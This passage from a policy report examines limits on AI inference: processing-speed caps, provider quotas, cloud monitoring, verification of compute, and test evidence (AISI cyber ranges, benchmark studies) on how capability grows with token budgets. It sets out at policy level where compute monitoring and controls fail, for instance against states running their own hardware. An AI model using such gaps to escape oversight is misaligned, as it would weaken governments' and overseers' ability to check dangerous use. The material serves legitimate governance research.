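### Two plans that cap processing speed

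*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, is a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. They argue that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and they want countries to agree on a response instead of having one imposed on them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the plan would prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and require a licence above 10¹⁷. It would also require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, with no fixed compute threshold.

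A speed cap also helps enforce the plan's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A facility running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need just over three years to reach that limit, which would give inspectors time to find a forbidden training run.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits on training compute and running speed in *Close the Gates* (2023). A later version of the plan, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, would prohibit speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP/s and require developers to report models that run at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In an example from the *Appendixes*, a cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep calculating.

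Aguirre wants compute limits that are as unambiguous as possible, because each country must be able to check that its rivals are obeying them. Software is easy to copy and change, but AI chips are scarce, and only a handful of companies can make them. Regulators can also count computing operations. Aguirre calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and treats the limits as a backstop to liability law and safety regulation. He includes inference as well as training because the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute for both.

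Aguirre concedes that AI below the caps could still cause serious disruption unless the caps were quite low. As chips got faster, the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and people would object on privacy grounds. Better algorithms could also make the caps obsolete. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a cap would become about 100 times less strict in five years.

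Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which would put all the most advanced AI development under one international body, but he thinks it would take more political will than his own plan.

The 10²⁰ FLOP/s figure that Aguirre proposes as a ceiling has a precedent in the 2023 US executive order, which used it only to require reports. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the reporting duties applied to data centres with fast internal networks and that theoretical capacity.

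### The caps in chips and megawatts

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at full speed. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a facility with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip.

| Processing speed | Rule | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path* requires a licence above this | 100 | 0.1 MW |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Aguirre requires reports above this | 1,000 | 1 MW |
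| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path* prohibits more | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Aguirre prohibits more | 100,000 | 100 MW |

Reaching the same speed takes fewer of the newer chips. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's later B200s. That tenfold difference roughly holds if the B200s use 4-bit numbers and the H100s use 16-bit ones. If both use 16-bit numbers, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, and reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 440 B200s. Companies often run models at lower precision than they used in training, so an agreement would have to specify which precision counts.

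Both prohibitions would affect the industry's largest sites. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes plans for single training clusters using up to 5 gigawatts. At one kilowatt per chip, a 5-gigawatt cluster would run at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 50 times Aguirre's cap and 500 times the cap in *A Narrow Path*.

However, neither plan's speed cap would limit the world's total inference. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If each performed like an H100, their owners could run them all across about 200 facilities under Aguirre's cap, or about 2,000 under the lower one. Users could also divide one job between sites, because separate attempts at the same task can run independently.

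### One budget inside a large facility

A facility-wide cap is far too coarse to limit a single task. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, called the active parameters, and each active parameter takes about two operations per token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a budget of 50 million tokens therefore takes

2 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 5 × 10⁷ tokens = 10¹⁹ operations.

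The true figure is usually lower, because the system can store its work on text it has already read and reuse it.

A standard server with eight H100s could perform 10¹⁹ operations in about 21 minutes at full speed. In practice, chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, especially when they serve only one user. At 1.5% of full speed, the job would take about a day, so a day is a reasonable rough estimate for one server. A facility running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would perform the same number of operations in ten seconds.

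AISI's hypothetical model succeeded 30% of the time with a budget of 50 million tokens, up from 5% with 2 million. An inspector watching the whole facility could not notice a run that small. It would use a tenth of 10²⁰ FLOP. In an online discussion of MIRI's thresholds, one commenter equated 10²⁰ FLOP with 27 hours on a single H100 and called a limit that low very impractical to enforce.

Much larger budgets are more visible. The table below assumes the earlier price of $2 per million tokens, with the whole facility running one job at full speed.

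| Budget | Operations | At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | At 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10¹⁹ | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| $1,000 | 10²⁰ | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| $1 million | 10²³ | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| $10 million | 10²⁴ | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |

At a tenth of full speed, each job would take ten times as long, so the caps would delay a $10 million job by days or weeks. That delay might matter if a government were trying to stop an attack in progress. The caps would not prevent the job, though, and they would make no practical difference to a $1,000 job.

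Lowering the cap would not solve this. An agreement would have to limit each user's hardware to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to keep a user from using 50 million tokens in a day. That is an eighth of one H100, which is in the range of a high-end gaming card.

The caps are better suited to the danger that worries Aguirre, runaway growth in AI capability. A copy of the example model that writes 100 tokens per second uses about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A facility at Aguirre's cap could therefore run at most 5 million copies at once, and one at the cap in *A Narrow Path* could run 500,000. Either cap would put some limit on the size of the AI workforce at one site, although 500,000 researchers that don't tire would still be a very large workforce.

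### What counts as one system?

Aguirre's definitions make his cap more complicated than a limit on data centers. Keep the Future Human defines the "inference compute rate" as the computation used to produce an AI system's next output, divided by the time since the previous output. This rate is roughly the speed of the whole cluster when the cluster runs one system, but it is much lower for each task when the cluster serves thousands of customers with separate tasks.

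The cap limits even less if inspectors apply it to each system separately. A model writing 100 tokens per second would need nearly six days to write 50 million tokens, and a user would have to run 50,000 copies of it on the same job to reach the level at which Aguirre requires reports.

His other cap comes closer to counting inference towards a training limit. It prohibits "output compute" from reaching 10²⁷ FLOP. Output compute includes every calculation that could have affected a particular output, including training, data preparation, and any other AI models that contributed. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, the larger model's training counts too. The cap would therefore cover inference used to produce training material, which MIRI's draft may leave out.

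But output compute counts an operation during inference the same as an operation during training. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, using another 10¹⁹ on one answer raises the total by 0.0001%. By Ord's rule, going from 2 million tokens to 50 million could improve the answer as much as using 9.5 times as much training compute. A cap on output compute therefore misses almost all of inference's effect on capability.

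### Limits on customers

A company that sells access to a model can limit compute in much smaller amounts than a facility-wide cap can. It knows which account made each request and how many tokens the request used, and it can refuse to continue. Samar Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* that a provider can change its customers' inference budgets by changing their quotas, without building anything new.

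Existing quotas are too generous to work as safety limits. According to documentation Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest numbered tier to send 30,000 input tokens per minute, or about 43 million per day. Customers on Tier 4 could send up to 10 million per minute, or 50 million in five minutes. Companies set these quotas mainly to manage billing, prevent abuse and share out their capacity.

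A stricter cap would soon affect ordinary customers. In the earlier serial-scaling example, the model reached the 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens, which cost $28 at $2 per million. A programmer who leaves an AI agent working on a large project could easily use that much. A cap at that level would interrupt many harmless jobs to stop a few dangerous ones.

Identity checks would let a provider give larger budgets to customers it trusts. A security company could prove who it is and explain why it needs to search for software flaws, while an unknown customer would keep a lower limit. Providers already have accounts and request logs, but Ansari distinguishes these from the full identity checks banks make. Goemans and colleagues note that critics think identity checks by cloud companies conflict with other rules, including privacy law.

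Providers can also review unusually large jobs. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies could require additional review before they deploy a model with extended reasoning. Providers could extend this idea to customers, where it works best for very large budgets. Few people have a good reason to use $1 million of inference on one task, so a provider could ask each customer who requests that much what it is for, but could not ask every customer who spends $100.

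### Monitoring by cloud companies

Some customers rent chips from a cloud company and run a model themselves, so no model provider sees their requests. Goemans and colleagues consider whether the cloud company could watch for misuse by examining what customers do or by measuring only how much computation they use.

Examining content is more informative but more intrusive. When the cloud company hosts the model, an automated system could keep and inspect logs only if it detected signs of a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. Customers who rent bare hardware would be harder to monitor without reading their private data. Doing so might require better confidential computing, which processes data on protected hardware without revealing it to the machine's owner. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable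 even then.

Watching only the amount of computation avoids some of these problems. It could help with tasks that attract misuse and benefit from a lot of inference, such as finding flaws in software. But it works only if the customer's usage stands out, and Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether it would, or for how long. The server-day calculation supports their doubt, because a cloud company can't reasonably suspect every customer who uses one server for a day.

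They think these methods are most promising when combined. A sudden rise in computation together with a warning from the content filter could justify checking specific logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work. This would produce fewer false alarms than either signal alone. Nobody has yet studied in depth whether such a system is feasible, and cloud companies would have to coordinate to run it.

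Privacy is a greater obstacle to regulating inference than to regulating training. A training run belongs to a developer, but an inference request may contain a user's medical history or business plans. Ansari compares monitoring requests to communications surveillance and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. One request may also involve a user, a provider, a data centre and a chip company in four different countries.

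### How ready are these measures?

Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference. Fifteen of them have components in commercial use, including token counts, account identities, request logs, access controls and rate limits. Two more could be ready in about two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

The fifteen are less complete than their ratings suggest. For example, a provider's token counter is a working product, but a regulator would also need assurance that the provider reports the counts honestly. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

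Ansari then asks how well each measure would work against people with different resources and roles. The roles include users, who send requests to somebody else's system, and deployers, who run the system.

| Adversary's resources | Measures adequate against a user | Measures adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

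Provider controls are therefore most useful against the least capable customers. They are still worth having, because larger budgets may bring dangerous abilities within reach of people with little skill, and a quota or an identity check is most likely to stop those people.

Ansari rates seventeen measures inadequate and three partly effective against a capable state that runs the model itself. The state owns the computers, so it controls the counters, filters and logs. Ansari includes rate limits among the three on the grounds that even a state must use a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. That rating seems generous here, because a state that wants a few dangerous answers doesn't need commercial scale.

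Ansari concludes that controls on inference need controls on hardware beneath them, since training and inference both need chips.

### What an agreement could check

A declared limit is the easiest thing to verify. An inspector could open an ordinary account and see whether the service stops at the declared budget. That test would cover the public product but not use by the developer's own staff or by customers with special contracts.

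Provider logs would show how much compute customers had used. The four large providers in Ansari's study already count tokens for each request, and auditors could compare those counts with bills. But providers may not keep the logs for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out. Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain advanced models on its cloud. This suggests that an agreement could set stricter rules for the models that matter most.

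The signatories could also pool records of requests that cross borders, which Ansari considers the measure best suited to an international agreement. Current records show which region handled a request but don't prove which chips processed it.

Aguirre would eventually require cryptographic proof of the compute and speed behind every output, so that an inspector would not have to trust the provider's own accounts. Ansari says a similar technology, a certificate showing which model and hardware produced an answer, needs five to ten years of research. Hardware that can prove which model it is running is closer, at two to three years, though most providers don't yet offer it for inference.

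Counting chips depends less on a provider's honesty than any other check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cites the visibility of large clusters as a main reason to build verification around compute. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can usually find an undisguised facility at 10 MW, the level at which *A Narrow Path* prohibits any greater computing speed. Satellites are unreliable below that level, so enforcing the licence requirements at 0.1 MW and 1 MW would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and tracking each chip from the factory onward. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to an owner. Further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

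Counting chips gives only an upper limit on how much inference their owner can do. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Two servers of that size could complete about two 50-million-token tasks per day at the low speed assumed earlier, and 138 at full speed.

Aguirre also suggests chips that stop after a set amount of computation and restart only when a governor renews their licence. This would turn the upper limit into an enforceable quota without requiring the governor to see the user's data. Without seeing that data, though, the governor could not tell whether the chips had worked on one dangerous task or a hundred harmless ones.

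The central difficulty with published weights is that a person who runs a downloaded model on their own machine leaves no provider logs and can remove any restraint that depends on the model's own training. Ansari finds no shared means of monitoring such use and relies instead on controlling the chips. But even if inspectors knew that a company owned two servers and that both had been busy all week, they would not know what compute budget the company had given to any task.

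## How far capability rises with the budget

How strict a training cap or safety margin needs to be depends on how much models gain from larger budgets, and the gains differ widely between tasks. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, all ten models in one study were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a set of hard medical questions, all six models tested in the same study had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. The gains probably differ mainly because a model can check its own work in some fields but not in others.

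### Cyber tests with 50 million tokens

The study AISI published in March 2026 was a joint project with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each organisation tested leading models, some released in November 2025 and some older, on part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. Both used software that summarised the earlier part of long runs.

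Success rates rose with the budget for both old and new models, but the newer models gained more. They made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve these tasks.

AISI ran enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to measure the exact rates. It also couldn't say precisely how much of the gain came from the models rather than the software around them. The models probably account for a good part of the gain, because newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of software.

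Extra tokens are eventually wasted on runs that have already gone wrong. For difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure fell at first as budgets grew, then rose. An attacker trying to save money would stop each run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start again, so attackers may not choose runs as long as the longest ones in a test.

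Models can finish some tasks only with a large budget. One example is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines, to copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. As of July 2026, AISI had not seen any model finish with a budget under 30 million tokens.

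With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The same version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, so the success rates don't apply to a company with a good security team.

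AISI has since built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards turned off, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Better training therefore still matters a lot, even in the field where large budgets have helped most.

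### Time horizons at two budgets

A larger budget also lets a model complete longer tasks. Testers measure this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI uses a success rate of 80%. It normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, to compare new models with old ones.

In July, AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. An agreement that required safeguards once a model could do an eight-hour cyber task would therefore cover the best models at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. For the best models, 20 times as many tokens gave a horizon only seven times as long, so each doubling of the horizon took nearly three times as many tokens on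 average.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at a budget one-twentieth that size. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger one. Raising the budget increased the result from 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings, which would take about six to eight months of model improvement at the slower rate.

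The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the others. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI said then that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5 million token cap, because the newest models succeeded too often. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the cap, and all six every time without it. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, it must have reached 14 hours by extending a fitted curve past its longest task. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better evidence, because the set includes tasks of both lengths.

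*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar effect from other research. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may not come from the budget, because retrying only the failed tasks would raise the score even with the same number of tokens.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

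AISI also looked at the fewest tokens that any AI agent had needed for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a skilled person, though individual tasks varied widely. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

Those figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. AISI also reports that the relationship is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If that describes how tokens rise with human time, a 40-hour task should need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, far less than the jump from millions to billions. But in Epoch AI's MirrorCode tests, which ask models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

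Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI users are spending more on inference. Models are completing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Users may also be spending more on compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task.

In the argument about training caps, Ord's exchange rate treats extra inference as a replacement for training. But if a model runs out of tokens halfway through a 20-hour task, a larger budget may only let it finish work it already had the skills to do. This probably explains some of the rise in AISI's curves. Testers with small budgets will still miss a real danger, but the rise doesn't mean that another tenfold increase in budget would let the model do work it had never learned.

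### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI examined whether the same pattern held outside cybersecurity. In their main experiment, they tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam without its multiple-choice questions, TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems), and the hard section of HealthBench (medical conversations, with each answer scored against a checklist written by doctors).

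The study also includes AISI's existing results for The Last Ones and for 71 short cyber tasks in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. This brings the total to 12 models, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven benchmarks.

In the main experiment, each model made five runs at each task without feedback and five in which the software showed whether its answers were right. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. To save tokens, the software ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

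The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level testers normally use. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest tested | Gain (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
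| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small because the largest budget was only 37% above the usual maximum. Relative to its size, that increase helped more than the one on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores barely moved even though the budget rose 625-fold.

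Inference budgets also matter for software, despite the tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's July article reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Testers already use large budgets for SWE-Bench Pro, so they capture most of the gain before reaching 16 million tokens.

The FrontierMath result is the least certain. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points equals solving 1.4 more. The problems are public, and newer models may have seen some during training. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models.

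On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack. A plateau can therefore mean that a model is too weak for a task or that it has little left to do, and a regulator needs the score to tell which.

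### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher on a benchmark because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens and runs out less often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach (which tasks a model solves in at least two of five runs), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many tokens it writes to solve them).

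| | Where newer models did better |
|---|---|
| Reach | All six benchmarks compared |
| Reliability | All except HealthBench |
| Efficiency | All except FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam |

The analysis leaves out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The gains in reach were largest on FrontierMath and the short cyber tasks, and in both cases they came mostly from harder problems. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

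Efficiency is hard to compare across models because newer ones solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model had solved, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

If newer models were only more efficient, someone with an old model could match them by buying more tokens. It is harder to make up for a rise in the highest score a model can reach. METR also thinks that new models typically reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached, however much was spent. This supports Ruiloba Portilla's argument that training limits what inference can add, although it doesn't show how dangerous a model below a given cap could become.

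It also shows why testers shouldn't compare models at one small budget. Newer models often outperform older ones mainly at large budgets, where they have enough tokens to finish the harder tasks. A company that keeps the same token limit each year could therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of one long run with ten shorter ones covered all five benchmarks in the main experiment.

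| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, a run counted as a success if its best answer scored above the median for all runs.

Splitting a token budget across ten runs began to beat spending it all on one run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. The other three benchmarks needed millions of tokens, because a short run at a programming or mathematics task often ends before the model has made much progress. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget because they make better use of a long run.

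HealthBench is unusual in that longer runs added almost nothing, yet the best of ten answers was much better than the answer from one run. But an ordinary user would have to recognise the best answer without the doctors' checklists used to identify it in the test.

### Why gains depend on checking answers

Humanity's Last Exam gives the clearest evidence that feedback matters. Later submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The 9.3 figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as solved if any submission was correct. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating itself and 2% because it ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would have done little for most of them.

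Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where later submissions added 16 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. It made no statistically significant difference on TerminalBench or FrontierMath. On both, models can run code and see the results, so they probably get much of the feedback they need that way. Feedback made no significant difference on HealthBench either, although models had no such tools there.

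*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares several ways of using tokens on 15 hard programming tasks. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Separate attempts | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Revising after feedback | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| One agent proposes, another reviews | 62.2% | 91.1% |

At 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback solved at least 97.8% of the tasks, while longer reasoning and separate attempts had levelled off well below 100%. The small fall for separate attempts is random variation. Each of the 15 tasks is worth 6.7 points, so small differences mean little.

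The test counted a set of separate attempts as a success if any of them worked, which is equivalent to having a perfect verifier pick the final answer. Separate attempts still did worse than methods that let the model use feedback along the way. A verifier can therefore help by showing a model what to change, as well as by picking out the best finished answer. This feedback is especially useful when no single attempt is likely to succeed.

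Checking also matters in training, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt. Models therefore get more practice in the fields where they can later check their own work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents do best on software tasks that need few new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources. It also cites METR's suggestion that models do well on MirrorCode because the tasks are precisely specified, because companies already train models on similar tasks, or both. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain from a larger budget comes from checking during use and how much from better training.

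### When the verifier makes mistakes

Users who can't reliably check answers can ask a model the same question many times and choose the most common answer, or have another model score each one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found in 2024 that both methods stop improving after several hundred attempts. In METR's account of their work, the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as they increased the number of attempts 10,000-fold. The selection methods therefore missed right answers that the extra attempts produced.

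*Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) compares majority voting with a method that tries to disprove individual claims within each solution. As four open models produced more solutions, voting often stopped improving or fluctuated, while claim checking tended to improve more steadily. The two methods' results were closer when the model already did very well.

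A simple calculation shows how mistakes by a verifier create a plateau. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The chance that it accepts any given attempt is

q = pa + (1 − p)b.

If the user makes up to k attempts and keeps the first answer that the verifier accepts, then

chance of ending with a right answer = [1 − (1 − q)^k] × pa ÷ q.

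The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 100% as k grows. The rest is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which stays the same however many attempts the user makes.

In the next table, 1% of attempts are right. The perfect verifier makes no mistakes, and the other two accept 90% of right answers.

| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% of wrong answers |
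|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 57% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 15.4% |

When a model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, a verifier that accepts one in 20 wrong answers will still pass mostly wrong answers. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 then adds almost no capability, even though the model has almost certainly found a right answer by the 1,000th.

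The calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent. In practice, a verifier may repeatedly accept the same convincing error, which could lower the plateau for some tasks.

Measuring these curves accurately also takes many answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, consider measuring accuracy when a verifier chooses among 1, 2 or up to 64 answers. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a tester using a standard method needs 192,000 answers to be 95% confident that the whole curve is accurate to within about three percentage points. They show that testers can save most of that effort if they only want to know how a model does on those questions, but a regulator who wants to know how it would do on similar tasks can't take the same shortcut.

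### AI research

METR (2026) tested AI agents on AI research that a computer can score, rather than research that depends on judgment. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave the agents a record-setting program from March 2026 that trained the model in about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on six attempts to speed it up.

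GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it retested their final programs. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and the agents had counted lucky runs as real gains. This is another form of the verifier problem, since an agent that relies on a noisy measurement can use up a large budget on false successes.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but their returns fell as spending rose. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of work to make the program 1% faster. The agents beat that rate only at low budgets, of at most about $3,000. Most of the money went on experiments, and METR thinks better software could reduce that cost without raising the maximum speedup much.

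Newer models might keep improving for longer as the budget grows. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In November, EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, when they had more compute and data. Because both increased, the result doesn't isolate the effect of inference.

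Models do much worse when the work calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, covers a wider range of research tasks than its earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one task models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can't tell which of its designs are useful will probably gain little from producing many more.

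### Biology and other fields with slow feedback

Evidence from cybersecurity is a poor guide to how much extra compute helps in biology, where experiments may take weeks to produce results. AISI expects extra compute to help less when feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable, though it treats this as an open question.

AISI reports that the best models now far exceed PhD-level experts on its biology questions and are quickly catching up in chemistry. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models have also made considerable progress at writing laboratory procedures and solving problems in the lab. These results compare successive models with experts, so they don't show how much any one model would gain from a larger inference budget.

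HealthBench is the closest benchmark to biology in McFadyen and colleagues' study, and its flat curve suggests that more tokens do little for questions that mainly test expert knowledge. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that the software around the models may have been poorly suited to the benchmark, or that the scoring may have been unable to detect further improvement. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, did the scoring. Advising a patient is also very different from helping someone carry out a long series of experiments.

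Slow feedback limits the gain from inference but doesn't remove it. Suppose 1% of a model's suggestions would work, and someone has the time and money to test ten of them in a laboratory. If they choose the ten at random, they have a 9.6% chance of finding at least one that works. If they first filter suggestions with the verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers, about 15% of those that pass will work. Testing ten of these gives an 81% chance of at least one success, and the model would need to make only about 170 suggestions to supply them.

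This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a filter that good exists, which may not be true for much of biology. But even an unreliable filter can help someone who can then run a few decisive tests. Testers who count only the model's first suggestion would miss that gain.

A reference budget for biology should therefore cover more than tokens. Someone who returns to the model after each experiment may get only a few rounds of advice in several months, and tokens may be a minor part of the cost. Testers could also set a time period, a number of experiments and the tools available for comparing suggestions. Larger token budgets may help with parts of the work that a computer can check, such as the code for analysing results, much as they help with other programming.

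### Why leaderboard data show earlier plateaus

The plateaus Ruiloba Portilla found in public benchmark data are compatible with AISI's rising curves. The leaderboard tests consist mostly of questions with short answers, while in AISI's cyber tasks models can use tools, retry after failing, and use thousands of times as many tokens. Scores on HealthBench, which is more like the leaderboard tests, also levelled off early in McFadyen and colleagues' study.

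Humanity's Last Exam appears in both sets of data, so it shows how much the testing method matters. Artificial Analysis scores a single answer, while McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as correct if any of many answers was right. By that measure, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Someone who can't check answers would gain less than 8.3 points, and might see a plateau close to the one on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

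McFadyen and colleagues' curves are better evidence of what a user would gain from a larger budget, because Ruiloba Portilla's averages also combine different models.

If an agreement based its safety margin on leaderboard data, the margin might be about right for a model that answers questions but much too small for one that carries out cyberattacks. A training cap applies to the whole model, so the drafters would have to base the margin on the dangerous task that extra inference helps most.

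## Whether cheap tests can predict performance at large budgets

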